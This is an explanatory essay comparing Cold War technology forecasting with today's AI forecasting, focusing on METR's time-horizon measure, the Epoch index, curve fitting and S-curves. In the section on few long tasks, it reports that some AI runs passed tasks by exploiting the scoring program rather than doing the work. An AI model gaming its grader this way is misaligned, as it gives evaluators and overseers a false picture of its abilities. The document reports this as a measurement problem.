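# Cold War technology forecasting and today's AI forecasting: shared methods, citations and lessons

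## The two groups of forecasters

Technological forecasting is the discipline of predicting how technologies will perform or when they will arrive, using stated methods. When forecasters write down their data and steps, other people can repeat or dispute the work. The discipline took shape in the United States after 1945, with military planners as its first customers. By the late 1960s, aerospace and electronics companies, civilian departments and some business schools had also taken it up.

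Since the mid-2010s, another set of organisations has done similar work on a single technology, artificial intelligence. The main ones, called the AI forecasters here, are METR, Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project, the Forecasting Research Institute, AI Impacts and Metaculus. They fit curves to past measurements, poll experts and write scenarios that give dates for future events. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, did much the same sixty years earlier. It is worth knowing whether the newer groups took their methods from the older field or developed them independently, and whether they avoid its mistakes.

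### Technological forecasting from 1945

In *Harnessing the Genie*, the Air Force historian Gorn (1988) begins the story in September 1944. Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, believed the technical talent he needed was in universities, not in any bureaucracy. He asked Theodore von Kármán, an aeronautics expert at the California Institute of Technology, to gather the most advanced ideas from wartime research and project them into the future. Arnold recalled, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward New Horizons*, that he wanted a look twenty years ahead and did not care when it arrived. Von Kármán recruited 33 academic colleagues. After a year of study in the United States, Europe and Asia, they delivered a report, also called *Toward New Horizons*, in fourteen volumes by Gorn's count and thirty-odd by the magazine's.

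*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) describes that report as arguably the start of modern technology forecasting. The earlier report pooled the judgement of eminent people. The Air Force liked the result enough to set up a permanent Scientific Advisory Board in 1947, and it repeated the exercise roughly every ten years, in 1957–58, 1964, 1975 and 1986. Gorn found that with each round, independent scientists played a smaller part and the service's own officers and engineers a larger one.

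RAND grew out of a collaboration between the Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company just after the war. Its researchers distrusted statistical extrapolation because data on new weapons were scarce and a single invention could make the past a poor guide, so they turned to experts instead. The sociologist Dayé (2020) observes in *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* that officials asked experts how to foresee the future, and the experts in effect told them to ask experts. The RAND researchers seem to have missed this oddity. The best-known product of their reliance on experts was Delphi, a panel method in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. RAND ran the first Delphi study in 1951.

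Forecasting became fashionable in the early 1960s. In *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, the historian Andersson (2012) links the boom to a group of American institutions interested in security policy, including RAND and the Ford Foundation. Military sponsors wanted to anticipate Soviet nuclear strategy, while civilian sponsors hoped forecasting would bring more clarity to economic and social policy. Olaf Helmer of RAND claimed that a theory of prediction would let people deal with political problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry".

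Cold War forecasting was more modest in practice. In October 1967 speakers from RAND, Lockheed, the Census Bureau, the Navy and TRW, an aerospace and electronics company, met at Alamogordo, New Mexico. According to the proceedings, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research's *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, Norman Dalkey of RAND told them he knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used Delphi to support a specific policy decision. In the National Materials Advisory Board's *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971), written for the Defense Department, a committee found that forecasters often had no reliable series of past measurements, even for mature technologies, and that the field's jargon sometimes confused the managers it was meant to help. *Technological Forecasting in Perspective*, a 1966 journal article, opens with the remark that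 government and industrial leaders increasingly used the term "technological forecasting" but agreed little on its meaning.

Still, the field spread well beyond weapons. Gray and Nagy (1974), in *Annotated Bibliography on Technological Forecasting*, compiled more than a hundred references for the Social Security Administration, which needed to guess what computers it would be able to buy. Seven people come up again and again in this literature:

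- Ralph Lenz was an Air Force planner at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. As a student at MIT, Lenz (1959), in *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting*, took up the problem of making forecasting procedures explicit.
- Robert Ayres wrote a 1969 textbook on forecasting and long-range planning, and did much to promote the envelope curve, a curve drawn along the best performance reached by a succession of different technologies serving the same function.
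- Joseph Martino, an Air Force officer, co-edited the Alamogordo proceedings, wrote a 750-page textbook for decision-makers (1972) and measured how far Delphi panels spread out as the events in question grew more remote.
- Erich Jantsch surveyed the methods and the organisations that used them for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 1967, in a book that shares its title with the 1966 article.
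- Olaf Helmer, a logician, helped to create Delphi and ran, with Theodore Gordon, the 1964 RAND study that made it famous.
- Norman Dalkey, Helmer's colleague, also helped to create Delphi, and tested it on questions whose answers he could look up.
- Harold Linstone, a planner at Lockheed and later a professor, founded the journal now called *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 1969 and co-edited the main handbook on Delphi.

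### Terms that both groups use

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. If the best engine of its type delivered 200 units of power in 1950, 250 in 1955 and 300 in 1960, a forecaster who extends a straight line through these points expects 350 in 1965. The forecast assumes that whatever increased power before 1960 will continue to have the same effect, and the National Research Council's committee warns that extrapolation becomes unreliable when those driving forces change.

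In that example the quantity grows by the same amount in each period, whereas exponential growth means growth by the same factor. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows 10% a year reaches 110, then 121, then about 133, and the yearly gain keeps getting larger. Forecasters like to plot such a quantity on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same number, because exponential growth then appears as a straight line.

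The doubling time is the time a quantity growing exponentially takes to double. If a quantity rises from N₁ to N₂ over a period t, the doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁).

A measure that goes from 5 to 40 in six years has doubled three times, so its doubling time is two years. A measure that grows 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years. Small errors in a doubling time matter a good deal over long periods. In twelve years, a quantity grows 64-fold if it doubles every two years and 16-fold if it doubles every three.

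An S-curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k sets how steep the rise is, and t₀ is the moment at which the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Set the ceiling at 100, k at 1 and the halfway point at year 5. The values for years 0 to 2 are about 0.7, 1.8 and 4.7, and each is roughly 2.6 or 2.7 times the one before, so a forecaster standing in year 2 would see what looks like exponential growth. Continuing at that factor gives about 230 in year 6. The true value in year 6 is 73, and no later value ever passes 100.

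The median is the middle answer when a group's answers are put in order. Quartiles divide the ordered answers into four equal parts, and the interquartile range, from the lower quartile to the upper, covers the middle half. If seven experts date an invention to 1970, 1975, 1980, 1985, 1990, 2000 and 2050, the median is 1985 and the interquartile range is 1975 to 2000. The average is nearly 1993, because the 2050 answer pulls it upward. One advantage of the median is that extreme answers affect it less. Dalkey told the Alamogordo audience that the median had also proved the most useful summary RAND had tried for numerical estimates.

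Moore's law is the best-known trend in computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on an integrated circuit was doubling about every year. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years, which multiplies the number by about 32 in ten years. The law is a pattern in the industry's history, and physics does not guarantee that it will continue.

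### The AI forecasters

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also been timed doing. From the results it calculates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR then plots the horizons of successive systems by release date and calculates how long they take to double. It is funded by donations, a large part of them through the philanthropic Audacious Project. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it access to their models and free computing credits. The same companies cite its measurements when they describe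 their own progress.

Epoch AI maintains public databases of AI models, with estimates of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which statistically combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score. Much of its money has come from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Epoch also does commissioned work, including FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science backed by some thirty governments, has used data from both Epoch and METR.

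The AI Futures Project is much smaller. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, leads it, and grants and individual donations fund it. It publishes numerical models of when particular AI capabilities will arrive, but is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. A scenario narrates one possible future as a sequence of events, and this one runs month by month. *AI 2027* quickly found readers outside the field, including JD Vance, the US Vice President, who said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it.

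The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to specialists and to "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and publishes the medians and spread of their answers. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent decades scoring the predictions of political experts, helped found it. The institute writes for policymakers and grant-makers, and Coefficient Giving has been its main funder.

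AI Impacts, which Katja Grace runs, is an older and smaller research group that has also depended on philanthropic grants. It surveys researchers who have published at the leading machine-learning conferences and asks them when AI will reach particular milestones. Its 2023 survey drew 2,778 respondents. Journalists and policy writers often quote the median dates as what "AI researchers think".

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register a forecast. It combines the forecasts on each question into one figure, which changes as people revise their forecasts, and scores each forecaster once the answer is known. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter, and its funding comes from grants and from forecasting contests that outside organisations sponsor. Many other writers, including some at the groups above, use its questions on the arrival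 of general AI as a convenient measure of opinion.

### Three ways a method can turn up in both places

One of these groups might ask a panel the same question several times and show the members a summary between rounds, as RAND did. If its staff had read the RAND papers and cited them, the method counts as inherited with citation.

They may instead have learned the procedure from a management textbook, a colleague, or later research that had adopted it. In that case the method still comes from RAND, but the staff may cite only the textbook, or nothing at all, and may not know where the textbook got it.

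Independent invention is also possible, and quite likely for simple techniques. Anyone whose measurements rise by a steady factor is likely to plot them on a logarithmic scale eventually. Moore, a chemist running a laboratory, did so in 1965 for an electronics magazine and had no need of a forecasting literature.

Reference lists can show whether a method was borrowed from Cold War forecasting in some cases but not others. A citation proves that an author knew of the older work, though authors sometimes find the precedent after the method is in use. A missing citation is equally consistent with independent invention and with an intermediary nobody mentioned. The claim that someone "rediscovered" a Cold War method therefore needs further evidence, such as what the people involved had read or where they had trained.

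### The older field's lessons

Criticism started early and came from inside. Gray and Nagy summarise a 1969 article by Edward Roberts in the first volume of Linstone's journal, which faults the forecasting systems then in use in government for their cost, dubious accuracy, inflexibility and limited impact. Later critics had the advantage of seeing how the forecasts turned out. The main lessons come to six:

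- A curve can fit its data well and still track the wrong measure of how good a technology is.
- Growth that looks exponential may be the lower part of an S-curve whose ceiling nobody has yet seen.
- Experts can converge on the same answer and be wrong together.
- Whoever pays for a forecast may have an interest in what it shows.
- Forecasters go on relying on core assumptions that are already out of date, a habit that the political scientist William Ascher named assumption drag.
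- If nobody goes back to compare forecasts with what happened, nobody finds out which methods work.

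## Choosing the quantity to measure

Before extending a trend, a forecaster has to choose what to measure. Forecasters call this the figure of merit, the single measured quantity that stands for how good a technology is. An aircraft engine has a thrust, a weight, a fuel consumption, a price and a service life, and a forecaster could fit a curve to the history of any of them, but the curves may show different rates of progress. If engineers double an engine's thrust by making it twice as heavy, a chart of thrust shows fast progress and a chart of thrust per kilogram shows none.

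### What the older field asked of a measure

At the 1967 Alamogordo symposium, Joseph Martino described a vicious circle in which nobody can build a model without data and "without a model, you don't know what data to gather". He was talking about international relations, but engine forecasters faced the same difficulty. In the symposium proceedings, published by the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Marvin Cetron and Donald Smith of the Navy's laboratories avoided it by starting from the job the Navy wanted done.

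Cetron and Smith started with a mission, such as hunting submarines, and used it to determine what kind of vehicle the Navy needed. They then identified the functions the vehicle had to perform, among them detection, propulsion and attack, and chose quantities to measure for each one. For propulsion, these were the weight of the machinery relative to its power, its reliability and its noise. They then repeated the step for the parts of the propulsion system. A submarine hunter may gain more from a quieter engine than from a stronger one, and a planner who charts only horsepower would miss this.

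Cetron and Smith's paper opens with three forecasts for 1980: fuel cells that last two years, marine gas turbines that run at inlet temperatures of 2,300°F, and marine steam plants with half the volume. Each forecast uses a different quantity, so a reader cannot use them to compare the three machines. Inlet temperature, for example, matters to a turbine designer but does not apply to a fuel cell. Power per unit of weight or volume, which they also charted for gas turbines, would apply to all three.

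Martino's 1972 textbook turned this sort of practice into rules. A measure should express the function users want rather than a feature of one design, and it should apply to every competing technique the forecaster means to cover. Every point on the chart should have the same definition and come from the same stage of development, so a laboratory prototype should not be plotted on the same line as a machine in service.

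Commander G. D. Hamilton, who worked on the Navy's weather forecasts, unintentionally gave the symposium two good examples of comparable measurements. He charted the time and cost of five million meteorological calculations on successive computers, a test that could be run on any make of computer. He also explained that the United States could use data from China in a weather map, despite having no diplomatic relations with it, because both countries used the same code and took readings at the same two hours each day. He said readings taken at different times would have been useless.

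### Composite scores

Users usually care about several characteristics at once, and a composite score combines them into one number. The simplest kind divides each characteristic by a reference value, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose engine A has 1.2 times the reference power-to-weight ratio and 0.9 times the reference fuel economy, while engine B has 1.0 and 1.1. With a weight of 0.7 on power-to-weight and 0.3 on economy, A scores 1.11 and B scores 1.03. If the forecaster swaps the weights, the ranking reverses, with A scoring 0.99 and B scoring 1.07.

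In *Measuring Technological Change: Aircraft Turbine Engines* (1973), Arthur Alexander and J. R. Nelson of RAND set the weights from historical data using regression, a statistical method that finds the weights with which several quantities best predict another. They predicted the date on which an engine passed its military qualification test from characteristics such as thrust, weight, fuel consumption and turbine temperature. An engine's score is therefore a date. An engine that passed its test in 1961 with characteristics typical of 1965 was four years ahead of its time.

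A score in years is easy to explain to a general, and nobody has to argue about weights. But the regression sets the weights by fitting the engines' dates, so the typical engine's score rises by about one year per calendar year, however fast the technology is improving. The score is therefore useful for ranking engines against the trend but poor for detecting whether the trend has sped up.

### METR's time horizon, step by step

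METR's time horizon also condenses many results into one number with a familiar unit, but the unit is the working time of skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method.

METR began with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, its collection of software problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven were machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. The other 66 were single actions that take people one to 30 seconds, which METR wrote because AI systems from before 2023 could do little else. One three-second task asks which of four file names is a shell script. A nine-minute task asks for repairs to the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one asks for a tool for testing trading strategies to be made thirty times faster. A program scores every task. METR's later suite,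 Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks.

METR then timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR took the length of a task to be the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. For two people, this is the square root of their times multiplied together, so successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours rather than two and a half. For 21 tasks without any timings, researchers estimated the length.

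Each AI system attempted each task about eight times. An attempt counted as a success if it reached the score that the human testers also had to reach. That left a table of successes and failures, with a human time beside each task, and METR fitted this formula to it:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the probability that the system succeeds, t is the task's length in human time, and h is the system's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) = 1/2, so the system succeeds half the time.

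In this example, logs are to base 2, so one unit is one doubling. The system has a horizon of 60 minutes and an illustrative β of 0.6.

| Task length | log₂ h − log₂ t | Multiplied by 0.6 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | −4 | −2.4 | 8% |

The formula also gives the task length for a chosen success rate. For an 80% chance of success, the number inside σ must be ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings below 60 minutes, which is about 12 minutes. So a system with a "one-hour" horizon reaches even this modest reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real systems, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They had too few tasks to estimate a 95% horizon with any confidence.

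METR uses release dates only after this fit, when it plots the horizons against time. This is an improvement on RAND's engine scores, because the method doesn't force the horizons to rise at a steady pace, or to rise at all.

### An index without an outside unit

The Epoch Capabilities Index is more like a weighted engine score. In the version Anson Ho and colleagues described in 2025, a system's expected score on a benchmark is σ(a(C − D)), where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. The fit estimates all the values of C, D and a together from the results on all the benchmarks. It can put two systems that took different sets of benchmarks on the same scale if other systems took benchmarks from both sets.

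Epoch's method uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. METR also borrows from this theory, but it bases each task's difficulty on how long the task takes people, while Epoch infers difficulty from which systems succeed.

This leaves the index without a natural unit. If a system has a capability of 1 and takes two benchmarks with difficulties of 0 and 2, both with *a* equal to 1, the formula predicts scores of 73% and 27%. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 10, adding 100, and dividing *a* by 10 gives the system a capability of 110 and the benchmarks difficulties of 100 and 120, but the predictions are still 73% and 27%. The data fit both scales equally well, so Epoch has to choose one by convention. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe this as a trade-off in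 which the index can combine many benchmarks but is harder to interpret.

Some comparisons, such as ratios of growth rates, stay the same when the scale is shifted or stretched. METR used such a ratio in its November 2026 report on AI research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR measured Anthropic's models with the company's own version of the Epoch index and estimated that their scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the index doesn't show what work the newer models can do that the older ones could not.

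### Equal multiples, unequal gains

The time horizon avoids that difficulty only if human time is a fair guide to how hard a task is for a machine. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised METR's care in assembling its tasks but called the whole exercise flawed because it measured difficulty by human time. Nguyen and Fithian found a way to test part of this objection using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

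METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI system by the same amount, so difficulty plotted against the logarithm of human time is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data, and required only that it never slope downwards. They used the same curve for all 26 systems.

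The curve was nearly straight over most of its length and almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for AI systems than one that takes 3 minutes. A system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold increases. The flat stretch mainly affects systems of roughly GPT-4's generation, whose horizons METR estimated at 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for those systems fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

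A flexible curve will always fit old data at least as well as a straight one, so the paper also tested its models' predictions. It sorted the tasks into 79 families of related problems, split the families into five groups, and predicted success on each group with a model fitted to the other four. Both of its models beat the straight-line version on all twelve measures used to score the predictions. But most of the gain came from the systems inside the flat stretch, and for the strongest recent systems the curves nearly coincide. The criticism therefore applies much more to the middle of METR's chart than to its latest points.

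They also found that METR's repeated attempts provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of system-task pairs should have produced all successes or all failures, but 83% did. A system that fails a task once will probably fail it eight times, so the extra runs add little.

One of Nguyen and Fithian's models gives each system a time horizon and also an ability score, which, like Epoch's index, has no outside unit. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match), and more closely than the model's own horizons did. METR's straight line seems to measure a general ability quite well and then label it in minutes. The labels are roughly right where difficulty rises steadily with time, but misleading between 2 and 30 minutes.

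Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR's tasks represent real work and that the human times are sound, and tested only whether time predicts difficulty and whether it does so evenly. They see no reason why the relation should stay linear for tasks longer than those METR now has. If it flattens again somewhere beyond 30 hours, a model's horizon could rise sharply with little real improvement.

### Few long tasks, and runs that cheat

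To estimate the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the system fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. METR (2026) acknowledged that even its updated suite had relatively few tasks too hard for the latest models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

The effect shows in the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She cites the shortage of long tasks and adds that the times humans need for them are more often guessed than measured. The journalist Timothy Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the estimate was twice that of the previous leader,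 a model only two months older. Because the interval was so wide, he could not tell whether progress had accelerated or the jump was a statistical artefact. David Rein, a METR researcher, had already warned on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

Cheating adds a different kind of uncertainty. Because a program scores each task, a system can sometimes pass by exploiting that program instead of doing the work. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

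The longest of these time horizons is at least 23 times the shortest. The difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. At the pace METR has recently measured, with horizons doubling about every four months, it equals roughly a year and a half of progress. METR did not regard the figures as robust. A reader who sees only one of them on a chart, without its scoring rule, cannot tell what it measures.

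### The new measures under the old rules

METR's starting point would probably have suited Cetron and Smith, because employers pay for hours of skilled work, not for test scores. But automatic scoring favours tasks with a clear right answer. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* bases much of its case on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. None of METR's tasks involves working with or competing against other agents, few require economising on a limited resource, and very few penalise a mistake severely.

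Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and changing conditions, to see how much messiness affects AI performance. For tasks of equal length, AI systems did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This gives some reassurance that the trend applies to messier work, but not that the measured level of performance does. They also say they cannot rule out slower progress on the work that would have to be automated to replace a software engineer.

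OpenAI's figures on its own research allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Those numbers imply a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, while METR's suite was giving recent models horizons of many hours or even days. The investor and writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice and that the gap is growing.

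OpenAI estimated its human times rather than measuring them, and its tasks and agents differ from METR's, so the gap between the two horizons is not a clean measurement of METR's error. The breakdown by type of work is more informative. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Some of that difference may come from the length of the tasks. The rest suggests that how long a task takes a person is only part of what a forecaster needs to know.

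METR has most recently responded by changing the tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI models had to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are closer to the automation of AI research, which is what interests METR, but human judgement introduces a new source of inconsistency.

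METR's measure meets the rule about competing techniques more easily. A person can attempt the tasks, and so can any AI system that can read instructions and use a computer, whatever its design. Epoch's index doesn't depend on design either. However, METR's horizon is less useful for other kinds of work. When METR tried the method on video understanding, it found little relation between how long tasks took people and whether AI succeeded, and said that the metric was not sound there. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found human time a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of paid work. METR's chart is therefore not a reliable measure of AI in general.

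The time horizon does worst on consistent records. Some lapses are small, such as METR's use of a close substitute for GPT-3, which was no longer available, with the result plotted at GPT-3's release date. The human times are a bigger problem. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the current tasks rely on an expert's estimate because METR had no valid timing. The times also depend heavily on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A "one-hour task" takes an hour for a competent person new to the project, but may take a few minutes for someone who knows it.

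*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much such errors affect the time horizons. METR averages only the successful human attempts. People who fail would probably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. Allowing for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

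The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation he tried. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had claimed only that they trusted the slope of the trend more than any particular model's horizon. An error that affects all the tasks equally raises or lowers every horizon by the same factor and leaves the slope unchanged. ErnestScribbler names one error that would change the slope, and METR has the data to check it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, the longest tasks look shorter than they should, recent models' horizons are too low compared with those of older ones, and the true trend is steeper than the one METR has drawn.

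## Fitting a growth curve and extending it

METR trusts the slope of its trend more than any single point on it. Forecasters have estimated such slopes in much the same way since the 1950s. They take the logarithm of each measurement, fit a straight line to the results, read the doubling time off the line and extend the line to a later date.

With logarithms to base 2, the line is

log₂ y = a + b·t,

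where y is the quantity, t is the date, and b is the number of doublings per year. The doubling time is then 1/b. The usual way to choose a and b is least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line as small as possible. The slope comes out as

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(log₂ yᵢ − m) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the average date and m is the average of the logarithms. Taking logarithms first means that a value twice the trend counts as much as a value half the trend. Without that step, the largest and most recent values would almost entirely determine the fit. The formula also gives more weight to points whose dates lie far from the average, so one very early measurement can tilt the whole line.

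Two points are enough for a rough growth curve. Kwa and colleagues gave GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings, in about 2,250 days, or one doubling every 193 days. The least-squares fit to all the leading models gave a doubling time of 207 days.

The forecaster must also choose whether to continue the fitted line or to start from the latest measurement and use only the line's slope. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay well above the line, so starting from the latest measurement would have brought every forecast date forward. Their extrapolation reached a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

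### The speed of aircraft

Cold War forecasters often used speed as an example. Robert Cockburn, of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, wrote in *A New Phase in Aviation?* that the speeds of military and civil aircraft had doubled every decade for more than fifty years. By one account, the US Air Force had used a longer version of the same history to argue for space flight. G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, describes in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961) a curve that members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew in 1953. He claims that it let officers predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth for good, shortly afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe flew past the Moon in January 1959.

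Stine's account, if accurate, describes a remarkably successful forecast, but he wrote it after both events and cites no Air Force document. He also says the officers drew the curve to convince people that the Air Force should get moving on space flight, so they had a reason to slant the forecast.

Stine's own use of the curve is better evidence of what the method could do, because he published his predictions before the dates arrived. He noticed that speed plotted on a logarithmic scale still bent upwards, so he rejected a constant doubling time as too conservative. His steeper curve reached near-infinite speed by 1982, but by then no crew had gone faster than Apollo 10's, which reached about 24,800 miles per hour in 1969. Stine extended other curves in the same way and concluded that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that by 1981 one person would control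 as much energy as the Sun generates. The forecast behind *AI 2027* also used a curve that bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, but its results were much less extreme.

The plain exponential did no better on space flight. Stine recalls that he and other science-fiction writers had used it and expected space flight around 1975. Fitting different formulas to the same history of speed therefore gave dates eighteen years apart.

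A chart in François Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace research advisory group, allows a cleaner check. It shows the speeds of US combat aircraft and extends them in two ways, as an exponential and as an S-curve. The S-curve has a ceiling of 17,400 miles per hour, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit, which the chart labels a natural limit. Its formula is

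y = 17,400 / (1 + 140·e^(−0.652x)),

with x in decades from 1920. The early growth rate of 0.652 per decade means a doubling every 10.6 years, close to Cockburn's figure. The table compares this S-curve with an exponential that has the same early growth.

| Year | S-curve (mph) | Exponential (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 450 | 460 |
| 1960 | 1,540 | 1,690 |
| 1980 | 4,580 | 6,210 |
| 2000 | 9,890 | 22,900 |

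Both curves match the record up to about 1960, when the fastest American fighters flew at around 1,500 miles per hour. The F-15, introduced in the 1970s, could reach about 1,650. The F-22, introduced in 2005, was no faster, and the F-35 is slower than either. Even the SR-71, a specialised reconnaissance aircraft, reached only 2,193 miles per hour when it set its record in 1976. The forecasts for 2000 were about six times too high on the S-curve and about fourteen times too high on the exponential.

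The S-curve's ceiling, orbital speed, is a real physical limit for an aircraft in level flight, but fighters stopped gaining speed long before they came near it. At two or three times the speed of sound, friction heats the airframe, fuel consumption rises sharply, and a pilot gains little in a fight from going faster. Cockburn had seen part of this. He argued that the factors behind the exponential growth had changed, that economics increasingly governed innovation, and that forecasters needed a new basis for prediction.

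Hetman reports that some critics call trend extrapolation "naive", though it remained the most popular method. He similarly advises analysts to "get behind the trend" and identify what produced it. If one of those causes shows signs of changing, the forecast should carry a warning. He also advises against extending a curve further than the length of the historical series can reasonably support.

### Why early points do not reveal a ceiling

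The table's first two rows are nearly the same for a reason that algebra makes plain. In the logistic formula, L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), the exponential term is very large long before the halfway date t₀, and the 1 beside it hardly matters. Dropping the 1 leaves

y(t) ≈ L·e^(k(t − t₀)),

which is an exponential with growth rate k. Dividing the exponential by the exact logistic value gives 1/(1 − y/L). When the logistic has reached 1% of its ceiling, the exponential is 1% too high. At 10% of the ceiling it is 11% too high, at 25% it is a third too high, and at the halfway point it is double the true value.

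Measurement error can easily hide gaps of this size. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was too wide to reveal a gap of a third. A forecaster with measurements that imprecise could see no sign of a ceiling even when the technology is a quarter of the way there.

Early data also fit a high ceiling about as well as a low one. Doubling L and moving t₀ later by ln 2/k, the early doubling time, leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged, so each doubling of the ceiling postpones the slowdown by only one doubling time. If time horizons double every four months, a ceiling of 1,000 hours instead of 100 adds about thirteen months of exponential growth. Anyone who thinks a ceiling exists can therefore be badly wrong about its height and still be roughly right about when growth will slow. But the early data alone don't show whether there is a ceiling at all.

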